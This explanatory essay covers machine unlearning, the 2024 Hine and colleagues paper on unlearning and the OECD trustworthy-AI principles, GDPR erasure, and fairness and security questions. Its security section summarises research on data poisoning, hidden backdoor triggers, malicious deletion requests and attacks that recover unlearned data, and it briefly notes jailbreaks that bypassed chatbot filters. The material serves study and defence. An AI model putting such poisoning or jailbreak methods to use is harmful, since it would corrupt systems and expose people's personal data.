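# Emmie Hine and co-authors on machine unlearning and trustworthy AI

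## What machine unlearning is and what the 2024 paper argues

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data no longer influence it, ideally with less computation than retraining it. Computer scientists have worked on the problem under that name since 2015, at first mainly so that companies could honour people's requests to delete their personal data. In *Supporting Trustworthy AI Through Machine Unlearning*, Hine, Novelli and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that unlearning can support all five of the principles for trustworthy AI set out by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as long as companies and regulators put certain safeguards in place.

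### How a record leaves its mark on a model

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training a neural network usually begins with random parameters. A program feeds in a small batch of examples, computes how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with each batch, often going through the whole dataset many times. Each adjustment builds on all the earlier ones, so a record used early in training affects everything that follows, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning*. They knew of no efficient way to measure a single record's effect on the parameters. Deleting the record from the database after training does not change the model, because the model runs on its parameters and no longer needs the database.

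In principle one can still measure a record's influence by comparison. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a score that trains many models with record $i$ and many without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{model gives } i \text{ its label} \mid i \text{ included}] - \Pr[\text{model gives } i \text{ its label} \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

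If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair", models trained on it may answer "chair" while models trained without it will not, so the score is high. A correctly labelled photograph of an ordinary cat scores near zero, because models can learn to recognise that cat from other cat photographs. Unlearning aims to remove only the difference that training on a photograph made. A model that has properly unlearned the ordinary cat photograph will therefore still recognise the cat, as would a model trained without it.

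This is why retraining from scratch on the remaining data is the standard for judging unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the standard formally. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the data whose influence must be removed. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained on $D$ without $F$. It is approximate if the two distributions are within a chosen distance of each other. Certified unlearning adds a mathematical bound on that distance.

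Hine and colleagues instead distinguish exact from approximate unlearning by procedure. In their account, exact unlearning involves some degree of retraining, while approximate unlearning alters the existing model's weights or architecture until the model resembles one that never learned from the data. Most methods fall into the same category under either definition, but the procedural one does not specify how close the resemblance has to be.

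Output suppression is different from unlearning. It uses a filter or further training to make a system less likely to produce certain content, but leaves the influence of the data in place. Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers on large language models now routinely call this unlearning too. Many tests conclude that a model has forgotten something when it stops giving the reference answer. A model that refuses every question on the subject easily passes these tests, even though a model retrained without the data might well have given a partly correct answer.

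### Datapoints, classes, labels and features

The forget set in these definitions consists of whole datapoints, such as one person's data or one artist's picture. Hine and colleagues say a model can also unlearn classes, labels and features. A class is a category into which a classifier sorts its inputs, such as "cat" or "dog", and a developer might want an image classifier to unlearn old classes when new ones reflect more cultural nuance. A label is the category someone assigned to a training example. Labels often overlap with classes, and they may be biased, or an attacker may have switched them. Features are the measurable properties that a model uses to make predictions, such as the length of an animal's snout. Their examples of features to unlearn are gender and race in a system that approves loans, and postal codes in one that predicts whether offenders will reoffend.

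For unlearning features and labels, Hine and co-authors rely on *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* by Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), which addresses sensitive information that can be spread across many records. A celebrity's leaked home address, for example, may appear in thousands of social media posts, and deleting every post would remove far more than the address. The method replaces the address with something harmless, estimates how the model's best parameters would have changed had it been trained on the corrected text, and applies that change directly. Warnecke and colleagues prove a bound on how much the result can differ from a retrained model for simple models such as logistic regression, but for deep neural networks they only measure speed and accuracy.

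Using one word for all four obscures a distinction that Triantafillou and colleagues draw between removing the influence of particular examples, which they call "untraining", and removing the whole pattern or concept that the examples represent, for which they would keep the word "unlearning". If a dataset holds many circles and a developer removes two, a perfectly retrained model still recognises circles. To check that the class "circle" is gone, the developer should compare the result with a model that never saw a circle. For a vaguer concept, it may be impossible to list every instance. A method that can remove datapoints may therefore be unable to remove a class.

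### Exact unlearning by sharding

The best-known exact method is SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), designed by Bourtoule and colleagues. It limits in advance how much of the system any record can influence. Suppose a company splits one million records at random into ten shards of 100,000 and trains a separate model on each shard alone. To classify something new, it runs all ten models and takes the majority vote. When a customer wants a record removed, the company deletes it from its shard and retrains that shard's model on the remaining 99,999 records. The other nine models were not trained on the record, so the result carries the same guarantee as retraining all ten, with a tenth of the computation.

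Now suppose that ten customers ask at once. Any one deletion misses a given shard with probability 0.9, and all ten miss it with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35. On average, then, the ten requests touch 6.5 of the ten shards. The general formula for $N$ records, $S$ shards and $K$ requests handled together gives the expected number of records to retrain on:

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)-K$$

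Here that comes to about 651,000 records, which reduces the saving over one full retraining from 90 per cent to 35. With thirty requests the saving is about 4 per cent, consistent with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops being worthwhile above three requests per shard. The company could instead serve the ten requests one by one, retraining on about 100,000 records each time. That adds up to a million records, as many as one full retraining but far fewer than the ten million needed for ten. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with twenty shards, about 150 scattered changes are enough to affect every shard.

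Slicing saves a little more time by adding the data within each shard in stages. The company saves the parameters before each stage, so it can restart training from the last state saved before the deleted record was added. For a single request, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average, and it takes extra storage.

The method's loss of accuracy depends on the task. With twenty shards of fifty slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues unlearned 8 records from a set of shopping data 4.63 times as fast as by retraining, and 18 from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast, losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast as retraining, and the share of pictures for which the right answer was among the model's top five fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each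 shard held too few examples of each category. In another test, starting from a model already trained on public images closed most of such a gap, but the guarantee then does not extend to those images. In the method's favour, Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that real deletion requests concern only about one record in a million.

Work on SISA continues for small image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026). For large language models, however, *From Domains to Instances* (2026) describes both SISA and retraining from scratch as too resource-intensive. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that exact methods typically need a special training procedure from the start, so they can't be used on models that already exist. Approximate unlearning is therefore usually the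 only kind available for the systems that most people now mean by "AI".

### From Google Spain to a "right to be unlearnt"

The legal demand for deletion is older than the methods of machine unlearning. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a forced sale of property over social security debts, naming Mario Costeja González as one of the owners. Years later a Google search for his name still led to the notices. Costeja complained to the Spanish data protection agency, which let the newspaper keep its page but told Google to remove the links. Google challenged the order in court. In its *Judgment in Case C-131/12* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine operator is responsible for its processing of personal data on pages that other people publish. Since then, people in the EU have been able to ask a search engine to remove certain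 results for their name.

Two years later EU legislators wrote a general right to erasure into Article 17 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. A person can require whoever controls their personal data to erase them "without undue delay" on any of six grounds:

- the data are no longer necessary for the purpose for which the controller collected or processed them;
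- the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains;
- the person objects to the processing and no overriding legitimate ground remains (for direct marketing, the objection alone is enough);
- the processing was unlawful;
- another law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a child.

A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers about the erasure request. The exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair, and legal claims. The article does not mention trained models, and lawyers disagree about what it requires for them. If it does apply to them, the requirement to erase data "without undue delay" limits how long a company using SISA could collect requests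 before acting on them to reduce retraining.

Cao and Yang named the field in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They noted that Google had already removed 171,183 links under the court's ruling, but objected that deleting a user's raw data does not address its "lineage", meaning everything that systems have computed from it. Besides protecting privacy, they wanted to repair security software that attackers had fed false examples and to clean up recommendations. For example, a colleague who had lent out a laptop kept getting news about a television show that the borrower had searched for. Their method rewrites a learning algorithm so that it depends on a few sums over the training data. To forget a record, one subtracts its share from each sum and recomputes the model. For one detector of malicious code, this took less than a second, while retraining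 took over a day. The method does not suit neural networks well, because each training step depends on the ones before it. SISA was a response to this problem.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Floridi (2023) brought the idea into philosophy. Floridi writes that recording information took effort for most of history, but that information now accumulates by default, and a "delete culture" has to decide what to remove. Deleting information makes it unavailable, as when the UK's data protection regulator ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a 2018 data scandal, to delete what it held. Blocking only makes information inaccessible. Blocking is cheap and easy to reverse, but also easy to get around. In Google Spain, Floridi's example, the notices stayed online, and anyone outside the EU, or with software that disguises their location, could still find them through Google.

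Because a chatbot such as ChatGPT is not a database, there seemed to be no record to delete. Its owner could scrap the model, retrain it at great expense, or block the output. Floridi saw unlearning as a fourth option. Blocking a chatbot's answer about Costeja's bankruptcy leaves the information in the model, where a clever prompt may extract it, whereas unlearning would remove it. Users might one day claim a "right to be unlearnt" from machine-learning systems, as they now claim a right to be forgotten from search engines. Floridi made this conditional on the technique working, because he thought the law should not require something impossible.

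Floridi's article closes with three risks. The first is misuse, for instance by an autocrat who has models unlearn inconvenient facts. The second, subtler risk is overuse, as developers who can unlearn cheaply may take data without permission and remove them only when someone complains. The third is that unlearning may be underused because blocking costs less. Floridi discloses that he sat on Google's Advisory Board, which advised the company on carrying out the 2014 ruling, and thanks Emmie Hine, Claudio Novelli and Mariarosaria Taddeo for conversations and feedback. The four submitted their joint paper that December.

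### The authors and their thesis

Hine was then a doctoral candidate in law, science and technology at the University of Bologna and KU Leuven, and had previously been a software engineer, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The published paper also lists Hine at Yale University's Digital Ethics Center, along with Novelli and Floridi, who both held posts in legal studies at Bologna too. Taddeo was at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The paper draws on their earlier work, including Novelli's on accountability in AI, Taddeo's on trust in AI for cybersecurity and Floridi's on group privacy.

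Their yardstick is the set of principles that the OECD adopted in May 2019 and updated in May 2024, and which now has 47 adherents. The five principles are:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
2. human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
3. transparency and explainability;
4. robustness, security and safety;
5. accountability.

Hine and colleagues chose the OECD's AI principles because they provide a shared standard. Many organisations have published ethical principles for AI, and two surveys, one co-written by Floridi, had found that these largely overlap. The OECD's version matches the common ground, has government backing and inspired the G20's principles. Using it makes the argument relevant in many countries. The standard is also easy to meet, because almost any useful technique could support a goal as broad as well-being in some way.

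The authors argue that unlearning can help turn such principles into practice, well beyond the right to be forgotten, the focus of earlier discussion. They add that unlearning carries ethical risks of its own. Taking up Floridi's worry about overuse, they warn against giving AI providers "*carte blanche*" to train on any data because they can remove it later. To contain the risks, they make recommendations under six headings: accessibility; transparency, explainability and recordkeeping; accuracy; certifiability; cybersecurity; and enforceability.

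*Science and Engineering Ethics* published the paper as a commentary in September 2024. The paper reports no experiments. Its figures on energy, accuracy and attacks come from other people's studies, many of which used models much smaller than today's chatbots.

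## Would removing data from a model protect privacy and satisfy the law?

Hine and colleagues start from the fact that models can reveal their training data. A chatbot can repeat passages it memorised in training, including people's email addresses and phone numbers, and the *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI over the same behaviour with copyrighted text. A classifier that fits its training data too closely can reveal those data when someone queries it with identical or very similar examples. Attackers can also use membership inference to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. Deleting the record from the company's files after training does not prevent any of these leaks.

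Many companies respond with filters that refuse certain requests, which in Floridi's terms block information without deleting it. Users have bypassed these filters with simple "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat a chatbot's restrictions, some of which extracted personal data. Hine and co-authors accept that blocking works for search engines, at least within a region, because a search engine receives a definite list of links to remove, but a chatbot may reveal the same fact in many different wordings.

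The GDPR does not settle what should happen to the model. It requires a company to "erase" personal data, but Hine and co-authors find that word inadequate, if it applies at all, when a model can still reveal the data after the original file has been deleted. They conclude that unlearning is "potentially necessary" to realise the right to erasure fully. No court had ruled on this when they wrote, so they appeal to the "spirit of the right". They also cite a 2020 draft from the UK data protection regulator, which indicated that some requests would require a company to retrain or delete its model. Unlearning could achieve the same result at lower cost.

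This argument shows that deleting the file is not enough and that a filter leaves the data's influence in the model, but not that unlearning would stop the leak or that the law requires it.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

The fullest criticism of such hopes comes from Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The 37 co-authors are computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, and include Nicolas Papernot, one of the designers of SISA. They presented a version in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Like Yoon and colleagues, they object to treating the removal of data's influence and the suppression of outputs as the same thing. They describe five mismatches between these methods and what policymakers hope to get from them:

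1. Suppressing an output does not remove the training data behind it.
2. Removing training data does not guarantee that the model will stop producing similar outputs.
3. A model is not equivalent to its outputs, which also depend on what users put into their prompts.
4. Controlling a model's outputs does not control what people do with them.
5. Both removal and suppression can damage knowledge that nobody meant to touch.

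If someone asks a company to remove a phone number and the company retrains its model without any document that contains it, the model could still generate the number, because it has learned from other documents what phone numbers look like. Removal only makes this less likely.

Even deciding what to remove is hard for a concept such as Spiderman. A company could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman it can find and still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, from which a model can learn the character's appearance. It could instead delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue, which might work, but the model would also lose a great deal that nobody objected to.

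In the most serious privacy example, a company retrains its model without one person's records, but the training data still include many similar people. A user types in the person's address and demographic details, and the model uses what it learned about the others to infer that the person has an illness. The inference may harm the person even if it is wrong. Exact unlearning does not protect against this, because a model never trained on the person's records would draw the same inference.

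This example also weakens Hine and colleagues' claim that unlearning datapoints can support group privacy, the idea that groups as well as individuals have an interest in not being profiled. They think this could matter especially for marginalised groups. But a group profile is a pattern across many people's records, and removing a few records usually won't change it. The pattern would change only if enough members withdrew their data, and the model might then become less accurate for those who remain, a danger Hine and colleagues also point out.

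The criticism does not undermine their account of leakage or their point that filters leave the data's influence in place, which Bogen and colleagues also make. But removing someone's data does not ensure that the model will reveal nothing about them. Approximate methods may also fail to remove the information. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested six methods on a small language model that had learned facts about invented authors. Four appeared successful on standard measures, but in a tougher test between 72.8 and 84.3 per cent of responses still revealed at least part of the targeted information, compared with 87.5 per cent for the untreated model.

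The appeal to the spirit of the right is also weaker than it looks. The right began in Google Spain as a right to have search results hidden. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that Google had to hide them only on its versions for EU member states, provided it prevented or seriously discouraged users there from reaching the links by other means. Bogen and colleagues observe that suppression comes closest to this idea of being forgotten. But a search engine points to pages that other people publish, while an AI company has used the personal data to build its own product. Someone who objects to that use has a reason to want the data removed even if the model never repeats it, though a working filter may be enough for someone who only fears that a chatbot will give out their address.

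### What a person might want from forgetting

Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, approach the question through the philosophy of memory. They distinguish three states that people call forgetting:

- never knowing something, or forgetting it so completely that one might never have known it;
- knowing something and then forgetting it imperfectly;
- knowing something but choosing not to act on it.

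For a model, these correspond to exact unlearning, approximate unlearning and output suppression.

Their main example is about an imaginary man called Dorian, whom anonymous users falsely accuse of fraud on a few internet forums. The accusations soon disappear from the web, but a company has already trained a language model on them. Because his name is unusual, the model strongly associates it with fraud and repeats the accusation even when users ask about something else.

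Retraining without the posts would give Dorian what he wants, because the accusation never spread beyond the forums and the model could not reconstruct it from other data. This makes his case different from those of the phone number and Spiderman. Removal works much better for a rare, memorised fact than for something the model can infer from other material.

Approximate unlearning would try to weaken the link to fraud while keeping the model's knowledge that Dorian is an entrepreneur and a skilled gardener. However, traces of the link might remain, and a determined user might extract them. A filter would leave the accusation in the model but normally keep users from seeing it. The company might also have to keep a record of the accusation so that the filter could recognise it, a problem Bogen and colleagues raise about filters in general. Aslam and colleagues give a real example of the limits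 of filtering. After users found that GitHub's programming assistant Copilot could reproduce public code almost exactly, GitHub blocked outputs that matched such code but did not remove what the model had learned from it.

Aslam and colleagues think Dorian could still object even if the filter were perfect. They compare him to citizens whose government has recorded their movements and promises never to use the information. The citizens object to the government having the information at all. The comparison suits Dorian because the model has memorised the accusation. It is less convincing for someone whose record left no recoverable trace in the model, because the model then contains nothing comparable to the government's file.

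Aslam and colleagues also rely on the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Nobody can demand that a friend completely forget an embarrassing evening, because people cannot erase memories at will. But a company can retrain a model, so it may have a duty to do so. Floridi applied a similar principle more cautiously when he made a "right to be unlearnt" conditional on the technique working. Retraining does work, so the two positions are closer than they seem. The main difficulty is its cost, and the principle does not determine how much a company must spend on one person's request.

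### Artists who want to withdraw their work

Hine and colleagues extend their argument from personal data to art. In December 2022 Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, gave artists "around a couple of weeks" to opt out before it trained the next version. Hine and colleagues suggest that with unlearning, artists could withdraw their works at any time, even after training.

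For version 2.0 of its model, Stability AI had already removed much of the sexually explicit material from the training data and retrained, which made such images harder to generate. It left in the works of artists who had objected, as its founder Emad Mostaque confirmed. Aslam and colleagues conclude that exact unlearning is feasible and that the company chose not to use it for the artists. The episode is weaker evidence that the company could meet individual requests, because training one new version costs far less than retraining whenever an artist asks for removal.

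Older versions of Stable Diffusion still circulate online, and later retraining cannot remove a picture's influence from copies people already have. Aslam and colleagues also object that opt-outs leave artists to protect themselves. Withdrawal after training would have the same drawback, since artists would still have to find out that a company had used their work and then ask it to stop.

Artists who get their pictures removed might still see imitations of their work. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they include personal photographs in which the character appears. When asked for "Mickey Mouse", the model produces a recognisable likeness.

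Unlearning also doesn't match the distinctions that copyright law makes. US courts ask whether one work is "substantially similar" to the protected expression in another, and nobody has reduced that judgment to a formula a program could apply. The law permits some copying, for example in certain parodies, but an unlearning method can't distinguish a lawful parody from an unlawful copy.

A company sued by an artist might retrain its model without the artist's picture and argue that, if the new model still produces a similar image, the picture did not cause it. Bogen and colleagues reject this inference because other copies or adaptations of the picture may remain in the training data. A different image would not prove the artist's case either, since two training runs on identical data can produce noticeably different models.

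### What regulators require

A week before Hine and colleagues' paper appeared, the Irish data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data itself contains personal data. The board replied in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them, so regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that anyone could extract a person's training data from it directly, or obtain them by querying it, deliberately or by accident. The test covers every means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

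The opinion supports Hine and co-authors on leakage, but it also means that erasure from the model is not always an issue, because the GDPR does not apply to a truly anonymous model. People keep their rights over any training data the company still holds.

The board considered a company that trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. If the company can demonstrate that running the model no longer involves personal data, the earlier breach should not make its later use unlawful. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* that regulators can still punish the breach with fines or an order to erase the unlawfully processed data. But if unlearning ever worked well enough to make a model anonymous, a company could take data unlawfully, remove them later and keep using the model, which bears on Hine and co-authors'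 worry about giving companies *carte blanche*.

Experts and regulators disagree about how much a company must do when a model is not anonymous. Shrishak takes the stricter view in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report that the EDPB published in January 2025. Shrishak argues that erasure means deleting both the personal data and their influence on the model, and that retraining does this effectively, while approximate methods lack strong guarantees. The report dates from March 2024, before the opinion, and does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's official position.

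The French regulator, CNIL, gives more weight to cost. In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), it told companies to consider retraining whenever this was not disproportionate, perhaps at regular intervals to handle many requests together. In its current guidance, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), CNIL confirms that people have rights over models that are not anonymous, but describes the available remedies as either very expensive or imperfect. A company may weigh the sensitivity of the data and the potential harm from disclosure against the expense and other burdens of complying, including the computing power and environmental impact of retraining.

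CNIL gives the example of a public figure who asks for erasure from a language model that correctly informs users about public officials. Because retraining would cost so much, the company may in principle refuse. In *Models in the dark*, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the view of Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that Article 17 gives people a legal basis for demanding full retraining because no other method of unlearning has a theoretically proven guarantee. That overlooks SISA, but SISA doesn't help with most existing models, so their premise usually holds in practice.

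Article 17's wording favours them in some cases. Its exceptions do not include cost, which comes up only in the duty to tell other controllers about a request. CNIL derives its balancing test mainly from the right to object, under which a company may continue processing the data if it has compelling legitimate grounds. This reasoning fits people who object to otherwise lawful processing. It fits less well where the company processed the data unlawfully, or where someone has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground remains, because the article provides no comparable balancing test for those cases.

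Even under CNIL's approach, Dorian would have a much stronger claim than the public figure. The regulator specifically mentions people whom a model wrongly accuses of a crime. Dorian's first problem might be proving that the model contains anything about him. CNIL accepts that a company generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about a person, and suggests the company may ask the person for prompts that reveal the information. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that companies could turn this into a "dangerous loophole" by claiming they cannot identify the person and refusing to act.

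If retraining costs too much, such a person may get only a filter. CNIL also recommends that developers use robust filters to prevent the processing of personal data. Graßhoff and colleagues reply that a filter erases nothing from the model, and they see little role for it except as an emergency measure when every other remedy is disproportionate. Hine and colleagues' objection to filters is therefore technically sound, but a French company may sometimes satisfy its regulator with one.

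California consumers can ask a business to delete personal information it has collected, and the business must respond within 45 days, extendable to 90. According to Bogen and colleagues, the state's regulators also treat inferences about a consumer as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. In their 2026 law review article *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue that unlearning may satisfy privacy laws in form without serving their purpose. Even a model that behaves as if it had never seen someone's data, they write, may retain patterns that expose the person. If the standard is matching a model retrained from scratch without that data, the unlearning has not failed, because any such patterns must come from other data. But the person is still exposed, so Hutson and colleagues treat unlearning as a partial remedy, to be combined with collecting less data.

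## Would it make models fairer, safer, greener and more accountable?

### Removing gender from a loan model

The OECD principle that covers privacy also covers equality and non-discrimination. Hine and colleagues think unlearning could help with these too, for instance by removing gender from a biased loan model. They rely on Warnecke and colleagues' technique, which updates the model's parameters directly.

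The developer first finds every training record $z$ that contains the unwanted feature and makes a corrected copy $\tilde z$ with the feature set to zero. The fastest version of the method then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in one step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \tau\left(\sum \nabla \ell(\tilde z,\theta) - \sum \nabla \ell(z,\theta)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's error on a record, $\nabla \ell$ is the direction of parameter change that increases that error fastest, and $\tau$ is a small number that sets the step size. The update makes the model fit the corrected records better and the originals worse. Warnecke and colleagues prove that for many models, including several kinds of neural network, training with a feature set to zero is equivalent to training without it.

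Hine and colleagues call this a radical solution because the model can no longer use the feature for anything, including decisions where it did no harm. They add that unlearning features affected up to 40 per cent of the datapoints in one of Warnecke and colleagues' experiments. That figure is a poor guide to gender or race, because the share depends on how common the features are and the experiments removed as many as 120 at once, such as personal names from a spam filter's vocabulary. In another test on spam, removing 32 words affected 65 per cent of the emails, although accuracy fell only from 98.34 to 97.89 per cent. A lender that records every applicant's gender might have to correct its whole dataset to unlearn it.

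Warnecke and colleagues did not test whether unlearning makes a model fairer. In one experiment on census data, they blanked out the sex, race and marital status of randomly chosen people. They measured accuracy, speed and closeness to a retrained model, but did not compare how the model treated men and women.

Hine and colleagues acknowledge that removing a feature may leave proxies, which are other features from which a model can partly infer it. Suppose equal numbers of men and women with the same finances apply for loans, and a lender approves 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. Each applicant has one of two occupations, with 90 per cent of the women in the first and 90 per cent of the men in the second. A model trained on these decisions with occupation but not gender will learn to approve 42 per cent of applicants from the first occupation and 58 per cent from the second.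 It will approve 43.6 per cent of women and 56.4 per cent of men, so deleting gender narrows the gap from 20 percentage points to about 13.

A better unlearning method would not help, because a model retrained from scratch without gender would have the same gap. The lender could also delete occupation, but would then lose the legitimate information occupation gives about an applicant's income. Hine and colleagues suggest that removing particular datapoints or adding new ones may sometimes be better.

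A table of loan applications has a column for gender, but in a photograph, a feature such as the shape of a nose is spread over many pixels. Someone has to label the pictures before a developer can tell which ones show it. *Don't Forget Too Much* (2024) describes unlearning features without such labels as one of the most challenging versions of the task.

### When patients withdraw their records

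Unlearning can also make a model less fair, as Hine and colleagues warn, and medical researchers have since found evidence of this. In *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records in clinical artificial intelligence*, Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on real hospital records to screen emergency patients for COVID-19 and to predict shock or death in hospital. They used five existing unlearning methods to remove a random 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the training records. They then compared how often each model correctly identified ill patients and how often it raised false alarms across ethnic groups and hospitals. After unlearning, the models' performance varied more across the groups.

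Chen and colleagues link this to imbalance in the data. In one American dataset for predicting deaths in intensive care, 77.5 per cent of the records came from Caucasian patients and 1.6 per cent from Asian patients. Unlearning methods often damage what a model has learned from records similar to the deleted ones, and a small group has few records to begin with. The inequality grew even though the researchers chose which records to delete at random. If distrust of hospitals led patients from one minority to withdraw their records more often than others, those who stayed might fare even worse.

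The team also proposes a remedy, which calculates the parameter change that would make the model forget the records, then removes any part of that change that would reduce accuracy or fairness. In the team's tests, it forgot records more effectively and with less unfairness than the existing methods. But to balance results across ethnic groups, a developer has to know which group each patient belongs to. A hospital that had deleted ethnicity from its data to prevent discrimination could not make this correction.

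Unlearning cannot fix unfairness that comes from data a company never collected. Hine and colleagues illustrate this limit of their proposal with Google Photos, which labelled two Black people as "gorillas" in 2015. Google responded by removing the gorilla category from its search, and Apple later did the same. The training data contained too few pictures of Black people, so the companies needed more and better data. Unlearning the class "gorilla" would have prevented the insult, as the filter did, but the model would have remained just as bad at recognising Black people.

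### Repairing a model after someone corrupts its data

On security, Hine and colleagues mainly claim that unlearning can limit some kinds of data poisoning. They cite an experiment in which Warnecke and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs, by swapping labels between pairs of categories such as cats and trucks. The swaps reduced an image classifier's accuracy, normally 87 per cent, by 10 per cent on average. Unlearning the false labels took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 15 minutes for retraining. With 2,500 labels swapped, unlearning restored accuracy to nearly its original level.

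That summary is correct but leaves out that no method completely removed the effect of the swapped labels. When 10,000 labels were swapped, a fifth of the collection, no method repaired the model adequately. Ordinary fine-tuning, which here meant training the existing model for one more round on the corrected data, worked about as well and as quickly as the special unlearning method. The experiment is therefore better evidence for correcting labels than for any particular way of unlearning them. Fine-tuning did much worse in a separate test on a small language model that had memorised telephone numbers. It often left the numbers extractable, while Warnecke and colleagues' updates made extraction impossible by their measure.

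In the label experiment the researchers knew which labels were false, because they had swapped them themselves. A company that discovers an attack will usually find only some of the bad data. Hine and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and note that some techniques under development can work from a small subset. Their source is Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, who tested five approaches, including retraining from scratch, while varying the share of bad data that the developer had found:

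$$\alpha = \frac{\text{number of bad examples found}}{\text{number of bad examples in the training data}}$$

In one test, 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs carried a hidden pattern that taught the model to misclassify any picture containing it. Retraining without the bad photographs worked when the developer had found all of them, but did not help when the developer had found less than 80 per cent. Finding 80 per cent still leaves 100 bad photographs, or 0.2 per cent of the collection, and these can teach the retrained model the same error.

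A person who makes a deletion request specifies which data to remove, so retraining without that data is the standard that other methods try to match. Retraining fails against poisoning because it leaves in the bad examples that nobody has found, and a method that perfectly imitates retraining will fail in the same way. To succeed, a method has to remove the effect of those examples too.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, managed this when the developer had found just 10 per cent of the bad photographs. It shrinks parameters that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data. The hidden pattern depended on a few such parameters, so shrinking them also disabled the effect of the bad photographs that nobody had found. But accuracy on other pictures fell by about nine percentage points. In a second test, where half the cats were labelled "dog" and half the dogs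 "cat", the method did not work, because Goel and colleagues found that the confusion did not depend on a few unusually important parameters. No method handled both kinds of corruption well.

Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, have since built on the dampening method to remove hidden triggers, and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. But Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that practical methods that had worked in other settings failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning. They concluded that these methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when developers have identified less than 80 per cent of the bad data.

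### Requests that weaken a model

A company that accepts unlearning requests gives outsiders a way to change its model. Hine and colleagues suggest that malicious users could make a model unlearn a label that developers had added to reduce bias, or withdraw so many records from one group that the training data no longer represent that group properly. The second danger is more plausible because uneven performance appeared in the patient-record experiments without anyone trying to cause it.

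Hine and colleagues also cite two demonstrated attacks. In *Hidden Poison*, researchers planted examples that had little effect on a model's predictions until someone asked for some of them to be removed. The model then misclassified a chosen picture. Each deletion may look like an ordinary request, so a company that checks requests one at a time could easily miss the attack. The other attack, in *Hard to Forget* by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, increases the computation that unlearning requires. Some certified methods make quick approximate updates and retrain only when the accumulated error exceeds a set limit. Marchant and colleagues showed that suitably corrupted data can push the error over the limit sooner, so the company has to retrain more often. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that this significantly impeded unlearning in experiments.

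Unlearning can expose the data it removes. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) reports attacks that recovered information about deleted records, including in tests on chest X-rays and German credit data. These attacks do not show that every unlearning system is unsafe, but a company that offers unlearning as a defence must also protect the unlearning process from attack.

### The 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide

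The environmental argument is that unlearning saves energy by reducing the need to retrain models. Most chatbots are built on a type of neural network called a transformer. Hine and colleagues write that training one with 213 million parameters emits an estimated 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide or more, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. They cite a magazine article and the study it is based on, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019).

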